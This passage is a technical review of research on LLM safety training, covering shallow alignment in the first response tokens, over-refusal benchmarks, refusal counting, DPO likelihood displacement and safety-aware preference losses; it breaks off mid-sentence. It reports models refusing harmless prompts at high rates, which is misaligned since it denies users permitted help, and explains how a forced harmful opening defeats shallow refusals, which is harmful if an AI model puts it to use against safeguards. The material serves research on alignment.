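The first two tokens of the written refusal, "I cannot", account for 87% of the initial loss. Raising the chance of that opening from 1% to 90% removes 85% of the initial loss without changing the model's predictions for any later token.

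An opening like this is often enough to make the whole response safe. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to a Llama 2 7B model without safety training, which answered 68.6% of them harmfully. When they made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", it answered 2.1% harmfully. The same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B, also without safety training. The safety-trained versions of both models opened with a stock refusal phrase on more than 96% of the instructions.

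Qi and colleagues then measured where safety training had changed the models. They took a harmful answer to each instruction and, at each position $k$ in it, compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model with those of the base model, using the KL divergence

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

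where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest. Llama 2's chat models had gone through reinforcement learning as well as supervised training, so the pattern isn't peculiar to written refusals.

A model can assign a low probability to a harmful answer and still be likely to complete that answer once it has started. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first probability close to zero and leaves the second near one, the product is close to zero, but the model would still complete the answer if it produced the first token. A model trained this way can therefore produce harmful text when chance or deliberate manipulation makes its response start differently than usual.

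### Why the change stays near the start

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the pattern to the gradient in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw output for the target token is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. In the table, the slope is $-0.95$ for "I" and $-0.05$ for "with", so nearly all of the gradient comes from the opening. They prove that if the base model gives every correct next token after some position a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities from that position on is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how fast the raw outputs change with the parameters.

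Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. They regard values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language and say the results support a "soft" version of the assumption. But at 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the bound is $C$, which is no reduction. A token with that probability still has about half the slope of one with a probability near zero. The measurements are consistent with a tilt towards the opening, but the near-total concentration in the theorem would require much higher probabilities.

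Qi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that may matter more for harmful answers. Supervised refusal data hardly ever include a response that starts to comply and then stops, because people don't naturally write such responses. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful start, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

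"Shallow" describes the model's behaviour better than its internal representations. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), signs of harm become easier to read from a model's internal states as a harmful response gets longer, at least when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model doesn't act on this information. Training can also affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0.

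The training objective also affects how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in each layer's activations. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measured this separation in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It peaked in the middle layers after supervised refusal training, but rose gradually across the layers when the models were trained on written reasoning about whether a request is harmful, followed by the decision. These results concern depth in the network, not depth in the response.

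### Test sets for over-refusal

A model can also become too likely to refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, 25 in each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others involve a safe target, such as killing weeds, or a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". These are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

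In 2023, Llama 2 70B Chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, lowered these figures to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Mistral 7B Instruct refused almost no safe prompts, but it answered even the most unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe prompts to oversensitivity to particular words.

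Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to build a larger test set, *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and then rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The final set has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, plus 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

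Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Some newer models refused far fewer of the harmless prompts in the hard subset than their predecessors did: Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0%, while Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8%. The rate fell from 57.4% to 12.7% across successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

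The hard subset exaggerates everyday over-refusal because the researchers chose prompts that several models had refused. Some of these prompts may also deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate from the voting models' error rates that at most 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually harmful. The share in the hard subset is probably higher, since models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

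### Counting refusals

All these rates depend on what counts as a refusal. Phrase matching is a fast, inexpensive method that searches a response for wording such as "I'm sorry, but". Alternatively, a person or a language model can read the whole response. Cui and colleagues used phrase matching for the 80,000 prompts and GPT-4 as the grader for the smaller sets. On samples where they tried both, the two counts differed by 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B.

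Those differences are small next to a refusal rate of 50%, but less so next to GPT-4o's 6.7% on the hard subset. If they are differences between overall rates, mistakes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The phrases came from each model's own responses to 10,000 prompts, and a generic list might do worse. Phrase matching can miss a refusal that calls the question toxic and then offers a safer alternative. It can also count a response as safe when it apologises and then gives the harmful instructions, an error that favours models trained to produce a particular opening.

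People who label responses by hand need a rule for responses that partly refuse. Röttger and colleagues had two people label each response by hand, and the two agreed on 96.4% of Llama 2's. Some of its responses called killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggested ways to do it. Counting such partial refusals raises Llama 2's refusal rate from 38% to 59.6%, a much larger difference than the one between phrase matching and GPT-4. Cui and colleagues call refusal a false binary because a response can leave out the harmful part and still help.

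Refusal rates from different papers may not be comparable, so comparisons within one paper are safer. For the 7B chat version of Llama 2 on OR-Bench's hard subset, Cui and colleagues report 87.4% with GPT-4 as grader, whereas Xue and colleagues report 4.93% with phrase matching. The cause is unclear, and the counting method alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Why refusal spreads to harmless prompts

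A harmful training prompt usually contains a lot of harmless wording. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a model trained to refuse a request for help with creating a fake testimonial video also learns to associate refusal with "can you help me" and "create a video". They call such cues refusal triggers. To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training prompts, then rewrite the results in three steps, with each version less similar to the original.

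Before training, a version of Llama 3 8B without safety restrictions refused 3.6% of the cleaned prompts. After supervised training with $\alpha = 0.2$, it refused 71.4% of them and 45.4% of the least similar rewrites. These refusals can't come from wrong labels, since the refused training prompts were harmful.

Adding more harmless data didn't help much unless it resembled the harmful data. With about 22,000 general instructions in the mix, the model refused 57.2% of Koala, a set of ordinary user questions, and 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers instead, it refused 21.1% and 1.0%, but harmful answers on one test, SORRY-Bench, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but in their own results this model refused more often than before on all five harmless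 test sets. Mathematics problems share almost no wording with harmful requests, so triggers probably don't fully explain the 95.8% refusal rate.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread through gradients, which needn't depend on shared words. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing prompt $x$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on a harmful prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ by about

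$$\eta\; g(x) \cdot g(x').$$

If the gradients for two prompts point in similar directions, training a model to refuse one also trains it to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues measured a related quantity for the first response token, using 25 prompts of each kind. By this measure, harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful were highly similar throughout supervised training. Midway through, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form.

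Their remedy adds a step before refusal training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmless and harmful prompts, using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. The table shows results on OR-Bench prompts, which weren't part of that training, and on harmful prompts. "Added prompts" means adding the XSTest prompts to the ordinary supervised data.

| Model and training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
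|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, added prompts | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, separated first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 59% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, added prompts | 59% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B, separated first | 85% | 91% |

Over-refusal fell by more than half on both models, with little loss of safety. The new models' answers were somewhat worse; a language-model judge preferred them to the standard models' answers about 46% of the time.

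### Changing the objective

Several replacements for the standard loss aim at the missing depth. Qi and colleagues built recovery examples, in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The loss becomes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such examples plus ordinary instructions. When a response already contained five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on general instructions slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

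The effect of recovery examples on over-refusal depends on the harmless data used with them. In a similar setup, Xue and colleagues found that refusals of Koala questions rose from 7.8% to 33.3% when training included general instructions, but only to 12.2% with their trigger-based prompts.

Another option is to train the model to match a trusted model's distribution over next tokens instead of a single text. If the trusted model gives probability $q(v)$ to each possible next token $v$, the loss $-\sum_v q(v)\log \pi_\theta(v)$ is lowest when $\pi_\theta = q$. The model can then keep probability on both "Sorry" and "I" as openings, whereas training on a single target text raises the probability of one at the other's expense.

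Qi and colleagues tested a related loss to protect refusals during later training on other tasks. It still trains on one text, but it weakens the update on a token as the model's probability for it rises above the original model's. A constant $\beta_t$ controls how quickly the update weakens. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 1, $\beta_t = 2$ leaves 24% of the normal update and $\beta_t = 0.1$ leaves 95%. They used 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 3.2% of harmful instructions, compared with 23.4% under the standard loss, and its summaries were almost as good. By design, the method would also preserve any unnecessary refusals that the original model made.

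Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combine recovery examples with a term that makes harmful answers less likely:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\,s_\theta(x,\,y_h)}\big),$$

where $y_h$ is the harmful answer and $s_\theta$ is the same score that DPO uses. The push from this term fades as the harmful answer becomes rarer. With their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 1.3% of its initial strength once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 10. Simply minimising the probability has no such brake, and in their tests it badly damaged the model's general abilities. A weighted version gives extra weight to refusal tokens such as "cannot" that a safer model finds much more likely than the reference model does. A token that is 32 times as likely gets double weight.

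These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Harmful completions after a harmful start | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 40.9% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 45.6% |
| Dual objective | 5.5% | 40.7% |
| Weighted dual objective | 3.4% | 44.0% |

Recovery examples account for most of the improvement and don't increase over-refusal here. The weighted version halves the remaining harmful completions but raises the refusal rate on XSTest by about four percentage points over recovery examples alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some randomly cut openings of harmful responses were harmless, so the model learned to break off harmless responses too. The XSTest results need some caution because the paper counts 350 safe prompts where XSTest has 250, and it lists exactly the same rates for both dual objectives on a second model, Gemma 2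 2B. DPO did worse than recovery examples on both harmful completions and over-refusal because of how preference losses work.

Nguyen and colleagues compared standard supervised training with reasoning-augmented training and with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss. In each cell, the first number is the share of harmful prompts the model answered, and the second is the share of safe XSTest prompts it refused. Some of the harmful prompts were disguised.

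| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| With reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Standard supervised training has the highest rate of both errors on every model, except that the untrained models give harmful answers more often. The two errors therefore don't trade off at a fixed rate, despite the correlation Cui and colleagues found across models. ORPO's advantage is harder to interpret because it used a different training set, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. The reasoning-augmented results don't have this problem, but reasoning made no clear difference for Qwen3 on a harder set of adversarial prompts.

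The objective also matters when the training data are unrelated to safety. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks with six objectives, including supervised training, DPO, ORPO and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, then measured how often the models answered disguised harmful requests. The objectives hardly differed after a little training, but with more training, harmful answers rose most steeply under supervised training and DPO. On the mathematics data, ORPO ended with the lowest rate of harmful answers, 8.7%, with 60.0% mathematics accuracy. Including explicit requests for bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model ties that behaviour to the request, gave 73.5% accuracy and 9.3% harmful answers.

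Vennemeyer and colleagues also write that supervised training and DPO are consistently more vulnerable across domains, but their averages over all amounts of training don't support this. On the mathematics data, supervised training had the second-lowest average of the six objectives, at 8.5%, and the penalty had the highest, at 11.5%. On the other three datasets, all six averages lie between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. These figures cover only harmful answers, so they don't show whether an objective preserves good judgement or makes the model refuse more requests of every kind.

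## Why can preference training make a model refuse less?

Preference training compares a chosen response with a rejected one, and the DPO loss depends only on the margin between them. Training can widen that margin while making both responses less likely, if the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other responses. If the chosen and rejected responses are both refusals, some of it can go to harmful answers.

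### A lower loss with more compliance

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a dangerous request: two differently worded refusals, A and B, and a harmful answer. Annotators prefer refusal A to refusal B, and DPO trains on that pair with $\beta = 1$. The table gives the probability of each response before training and for two possible results of training.

| Response | Before | Result 1 | Result 2 |
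|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Harmful answer | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.189 | 0.189 |

In result 1, A's score is $\log(0.30/0.50) = -0.511$ and B's is $\log(0.05/0.40) = -2.079$. The margin is 1.569, so the loss falls by almost three quarters, to 0.189, while the chance of a harmful answer rises from 10% to 65%. In result 2, the model refuses slightly more than before, but the loss is the same as in result 1. This is because A is again six times as likely as B, and the formula has no term for the harmful answer.

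Which result occurs depends on how the network's parameters link the responses. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave the harmful answer's score unchanged. When the loss reached 0.189, the harmful answer's probability would have dropped to 7%. Real networks share parameters across responses, so training on one pair also changes the scores of other responses.

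### From "No" to "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

Their smallest experiment trained on single prompts with one-token responses. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a short round of supervised training on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Gemma 2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 while "yes" and "Yeah" gained. The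 shift was sometimes harmless. For example, training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were other spellings of "yes".

The explanation lies in how a network computes its outputs. It turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and it has another vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, called the token's unembedding. The raw output for a token is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair pushes the hidden embedding in the direction $W_c - W_r$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Any third token then gains in proportion to

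$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r \rangle.$$

Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at $-2$, "No" at $-1$ and "Yes" at $+1$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $+1$, which points towards "Yes". Moving the hidden embedding by $\delta$ in that direction changes the outputs for "Never", "No" and "Yes" by $-2\delta$, $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by $\delta$, as the loss requires, but both tokens become less likely relative to "Yes". If the three responses in the earlier example lay on the same scale, the harmful answer would reach 80% when the loss fell to 0.189.

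### Training on pairs of refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT, refuse unsafe prompts more often. Both already refused most unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it was the preferred response. If both had the same label, PairRM, the general-purpose judge mentioned earlier, picked the better one.

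DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. No pair favoured an answer over a refusal, but for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so most of the data only trained the models to prefer one refusal over another. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect.

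To find the responsible pairs in advance, they derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces at each position of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2.$$

The score is zero if the two sums are equal and $-\lVert H_c \rVert^2$ if they are at right angles. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each embedding freely. It also replaces a set of coefficients with 1, because the researchers found them to be mostly positive.

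Despite these simplifications, the score worked well on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest groups they gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the losses. The plain CHES score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because almost all the embeddings have positive inner products with one another and a longer rejected response adds more of these products to the score. The researchers therefore used a version that corrects for length on the refusal data.

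### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores made refusals rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again.

The alternative is to keep all the pairs and add the supervised loss on the chosen response, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. The total loss depends on the chosen response's probability as well as on the margin. In the three-response example, with equal weight on the two terms, the total starts at 1.386. It rises to 1.393 in result 1 and falls to 0.438 in result 2, so moving to result 1 no longer lowers the loss. In the experiments, the added term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate further. These rates cover unsafe prompts only.

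### Rankings that stay wrong

Displacement can happen even when the model ends up ranking the pair correctly, and often the model still ranks it incorrectly after training. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This differs from having a positive DPO margin, which only requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to be higher than it was under the reference model.

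Most of the preference-trained models tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Length is part of the reason, since every extra token lowers a text's probability and the chosen response is usually longer. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raised scores on the AlpacaFarm dataset from 40–42% to 53–54%.

Perfect training wouldn't always reach 100% either, because the KL penalty ties the model to its reference. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, and their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

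$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio exceeds 1. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 58, so perfect training corrects the ranking unless the reference model made the rejected response at least about 58 times as likely as the preferred one. On AlpacaFarm, real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the median idealised value over a range of $\beta$. Gemma 7B IT had the smallest gap (54% actual against 73% idealised, corrected for length) and Llama 2 7B Chat the largest (40% against 99%, uncorrected). The calculation requires the true value of $\alpha$, which most preference datasets don't record.

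The size of these gaps follows from the loss. Let $c = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta c}\big).$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on a pair with $c = 10$ must fall below 0.313 before its ranking flips, and the loss on a pair with $c = 50$ must fall below 0.0067. Log-ratios of that size are easy to reach in responses of hundreds of tokens. Meanwhile, the average loss can fall a long way as margins widen on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

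That is largely what happened when the researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, all on the same dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum. Accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was overfitting.

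### Win rate as the measure

Chen and colleagues warn that ranking accuracy doesn't measure a model's quality. A model could rank every pair correctly and still write poor text, because it may never write either response itself. They also measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's own response to another's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in the training of Pythia 2.8B, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling.

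Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can support without further assumptions. They set two conditions. When each model has just one response to a single prompt, the score must rise with the probability that a judge prefers the first model's response. In general, the score must also weight prompts and responses by how often they occur, including how often the model itself writes each response. They prove that the only measures meeting both conditions have the form

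$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big[f\big(P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model used for comparison and $f$ is any strictly increasing function. With $f(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it is measured on supplied responses that the model may hardly ever write. The DPO loss fails it too. Suppose a judge always prefers refusal A to refusal B, prefers either refusal to the harmful answer, and counts identical responses as half a win. Results 1 and 2 then have win rates of 27% and 63% against the original model, although their losses are equal. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

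Training directly for win rate is less successful than this argument suggests. In one set of reinforcement learning experiments, win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. The amount by which training reduced the loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did. Win rate, like a reward model, also rewards the less harmful of two harmful answers.

### Adding safety labels to the loss

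Ordinary preference data may favour a harmful answer because it is more helpful. Some newer losses therefore use two kinds of label, a preference based on helpfulness and a yes/no safety label for each response. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, first rearrange the data. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two trade places. If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped. Write $m$ for the DPO margin, and let $u_c$ and $u_r$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The loss is

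$$L_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \Delta\,(u_r - u_c)\big).$$

For a safe response paired with an unsafe one, the margin must reach $\Delta$ before the loss falls to DPO's value at a margin of zero. For two safe responses, the loss is the same as DPO's. The loss still depends only on the margin in both cases, so displacement remains possible. Kim and colleagues report safety close to 100% on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with both kinds of label, and acknowledge that this strictness makes the model more conservative.

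Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive a whole family of such losses. They subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response and work out the probability ratio that the best policy would have for each pair. Training then brings the model's ratio towards that target. The quantity that enters the loss is

$$R = e^{-\left(m - C(u_r - u_c)\right)}.$$

One member of the family, $\log(1+R)$, is the SafeDPO loss with $C$ in place of $\Delta$. The version that the paper recommends is, apart from a constant,

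$$L_{\text{BSO}} = \frac{1}{4}\left[\frac{R^{1+\lambda}}{1+\lambda} - \frac{R^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}\right].$$

BSO uses the same rules as SafeDPO for swapping and dropping pairs, but weights the pairs differently. In SafeDPO the weight of a pair is $R/(1+R)$, which never exceeds 1. In BSO it is $(R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda})/4$, which keeps growing for pairs with a safe and an unsafe response until the model separates them. The paper proves that the policy that minimizes the loss is the best safe policy, assuming the model can represent any policy and the data cover every possible response.

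With the recommended settings, $C = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a pair with one safe and one unsafe response has $R = e^{30}$ and a weight of about $10^{15}$ at the start of training, when $m = 0$. A pair of safe responses has a weight of 0.5. Training caps the length of the gradient, and by these formulas that cap must determine the size of most early steps. The weight also rises again once a pair is well separated. For two safe responses with a margin of 10, it is 1.8, while DPO's is 0.00005. If the label never varies, the loss has no lower limit, so nothing in it stops the margin from growing.

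BSO beat SafeDPO and three other methods on both helpfulness and harmlessness, for Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. The graders were networks from the group that built the dataset, though a separate language-model judge also ranked BSO first on Llama. The results depended heavily on the settings. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.6 made both measures fall sharply on Qwen, and setting $C$ to 40 or more made the model avoid more requests without making it safer. The paper has no test of over-refusal.

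### A penalty on each response

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, change what the loss depends on. Their loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The first part compares the two probabilities without the reference model, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly starts with a low loss. The constant $\tau$ lowers this loss further. The second part is zero when a response's probability is unchanged and grows as it rises or falls. Unlike DPO, Suan therefore penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability even when the margin improves.

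With the paper's settings, $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the Suan loss in the three-response example starts at 0.258 and falls to 0.109 in result 1 and 0.077 in result 2. The loss is now lower for the result with fewer harmful answers, but moving to result 1 still reduces it. That move would stop reducing the loss only if $\beta$ were above about 0.4.

Cherednichenko and Klypa tested the method on eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each one general instruction training and then preference training on pairs of safe and unsafe responses from the PKU data. The comparison included IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. These are averages over the eight models:

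| Training | Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Answer quality (MT-Bench, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 39.3% | 1.9% | 4.1 |
| DPO | 4.1% | 31.7% | 3.8 |
| IPO | 29.9% | 4.0% | 4.1 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3% | 20.6% | 3.0 |
| Suan | 10.1% | 4.0% | 4.2 |

Suan refuses about as few harmless prompts as IPO and gives a third as many harmful answers. It refuses far fewer harmless prompts than DPO, but it gave more harmful answers in 31 of 32 comparisons across four test sets and eight models, although the abstract describes its safety as superior.

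The comparison also favours Suan because the researchers chose its settings using three of the test sets and one of the models, while the other methods ran with their published defaults. This may have hurt SafeDPO most. Its quality score on Gemma 2 fell from 4.1 before preference training to 1.7, and the researchers note that safety figures mean little for models whose text has deteriorated that far.

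### When refusals rise instead

DPO cut harmful answers by about 90% in the Suan experiments, but in experiments by Razin and colleagues it cut refusals by about a third in Gemma and by more than half in Llama. Both used SORRY-Bench prompts. The starting models differed, but the preference pairs are the more likely cause of the opposite results. The Suan pairs matched a safe response with an unsafe one, while most pairs in the other study contained two refusals.

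Displacement occurred in both studies. On Gemma 2, DPO and SafeDPO made the chosen responses markedly less probable, but the model still became safer. The geometry behind the "No" and "Yes" results may explain why. When the rejected response is harmful, the difference between the two responses points away from compliance, so other refusals should become more likely. If the same shift also occurs on harmless prompts, it would explain some of DPO's over-refusal too.

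Other results fit this explanation. When Razin and colleagues repeated their training with human-labelled responses collected from many models, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals did not fall. In the dual-objective tests described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that DPO reduced harmful completions and slightly increased refusals on XSTest. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) paired a safer model's answers with the original model's. DPO on these pairs improved safety but made the text worse, a problem the researchers avoided by doing supervised training first.

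DPO therefore does not always make a model refuse less. The risk is greatest when developers further train a fairly safe model on pairs of its own responses. If a model refuses 95% of unsafe prompts, at least 90% of its pairs will contain two refusals, however the refusals are spread across prompts. Repeated rounds of preference training can create this situation even if the first round had well-separated pairs.

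Work from 2026 still treats displacement as an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for methods like DPO and proposes using ambiguous pairs only as signals of which direction is better, not as examples for a fixed loss. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of training separately for the chosen and rejected responses. The data rules in SafeDPO and BSO solve only part of the problem because they remove pairs of two unsafe responses but keep pairs of two safe ones, including the pairs of refusals that made Llama and Gemma refuse less.

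## Can a limit on average harm keep each answer safe?

A limit on average harm can't keep each answer safe, because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. A model can meet the limit even if many of its responses are harmful. Such limits are still useful because they require a scale with a fixed point between safe and unsafe, which preference losses lack.

### A cost model with a zero point

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two scoring networks where earlier work had trained one. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their annotators first marked each response safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm such as hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$ with the usual pairwise logistic loss. The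 harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model $C$ with the loss

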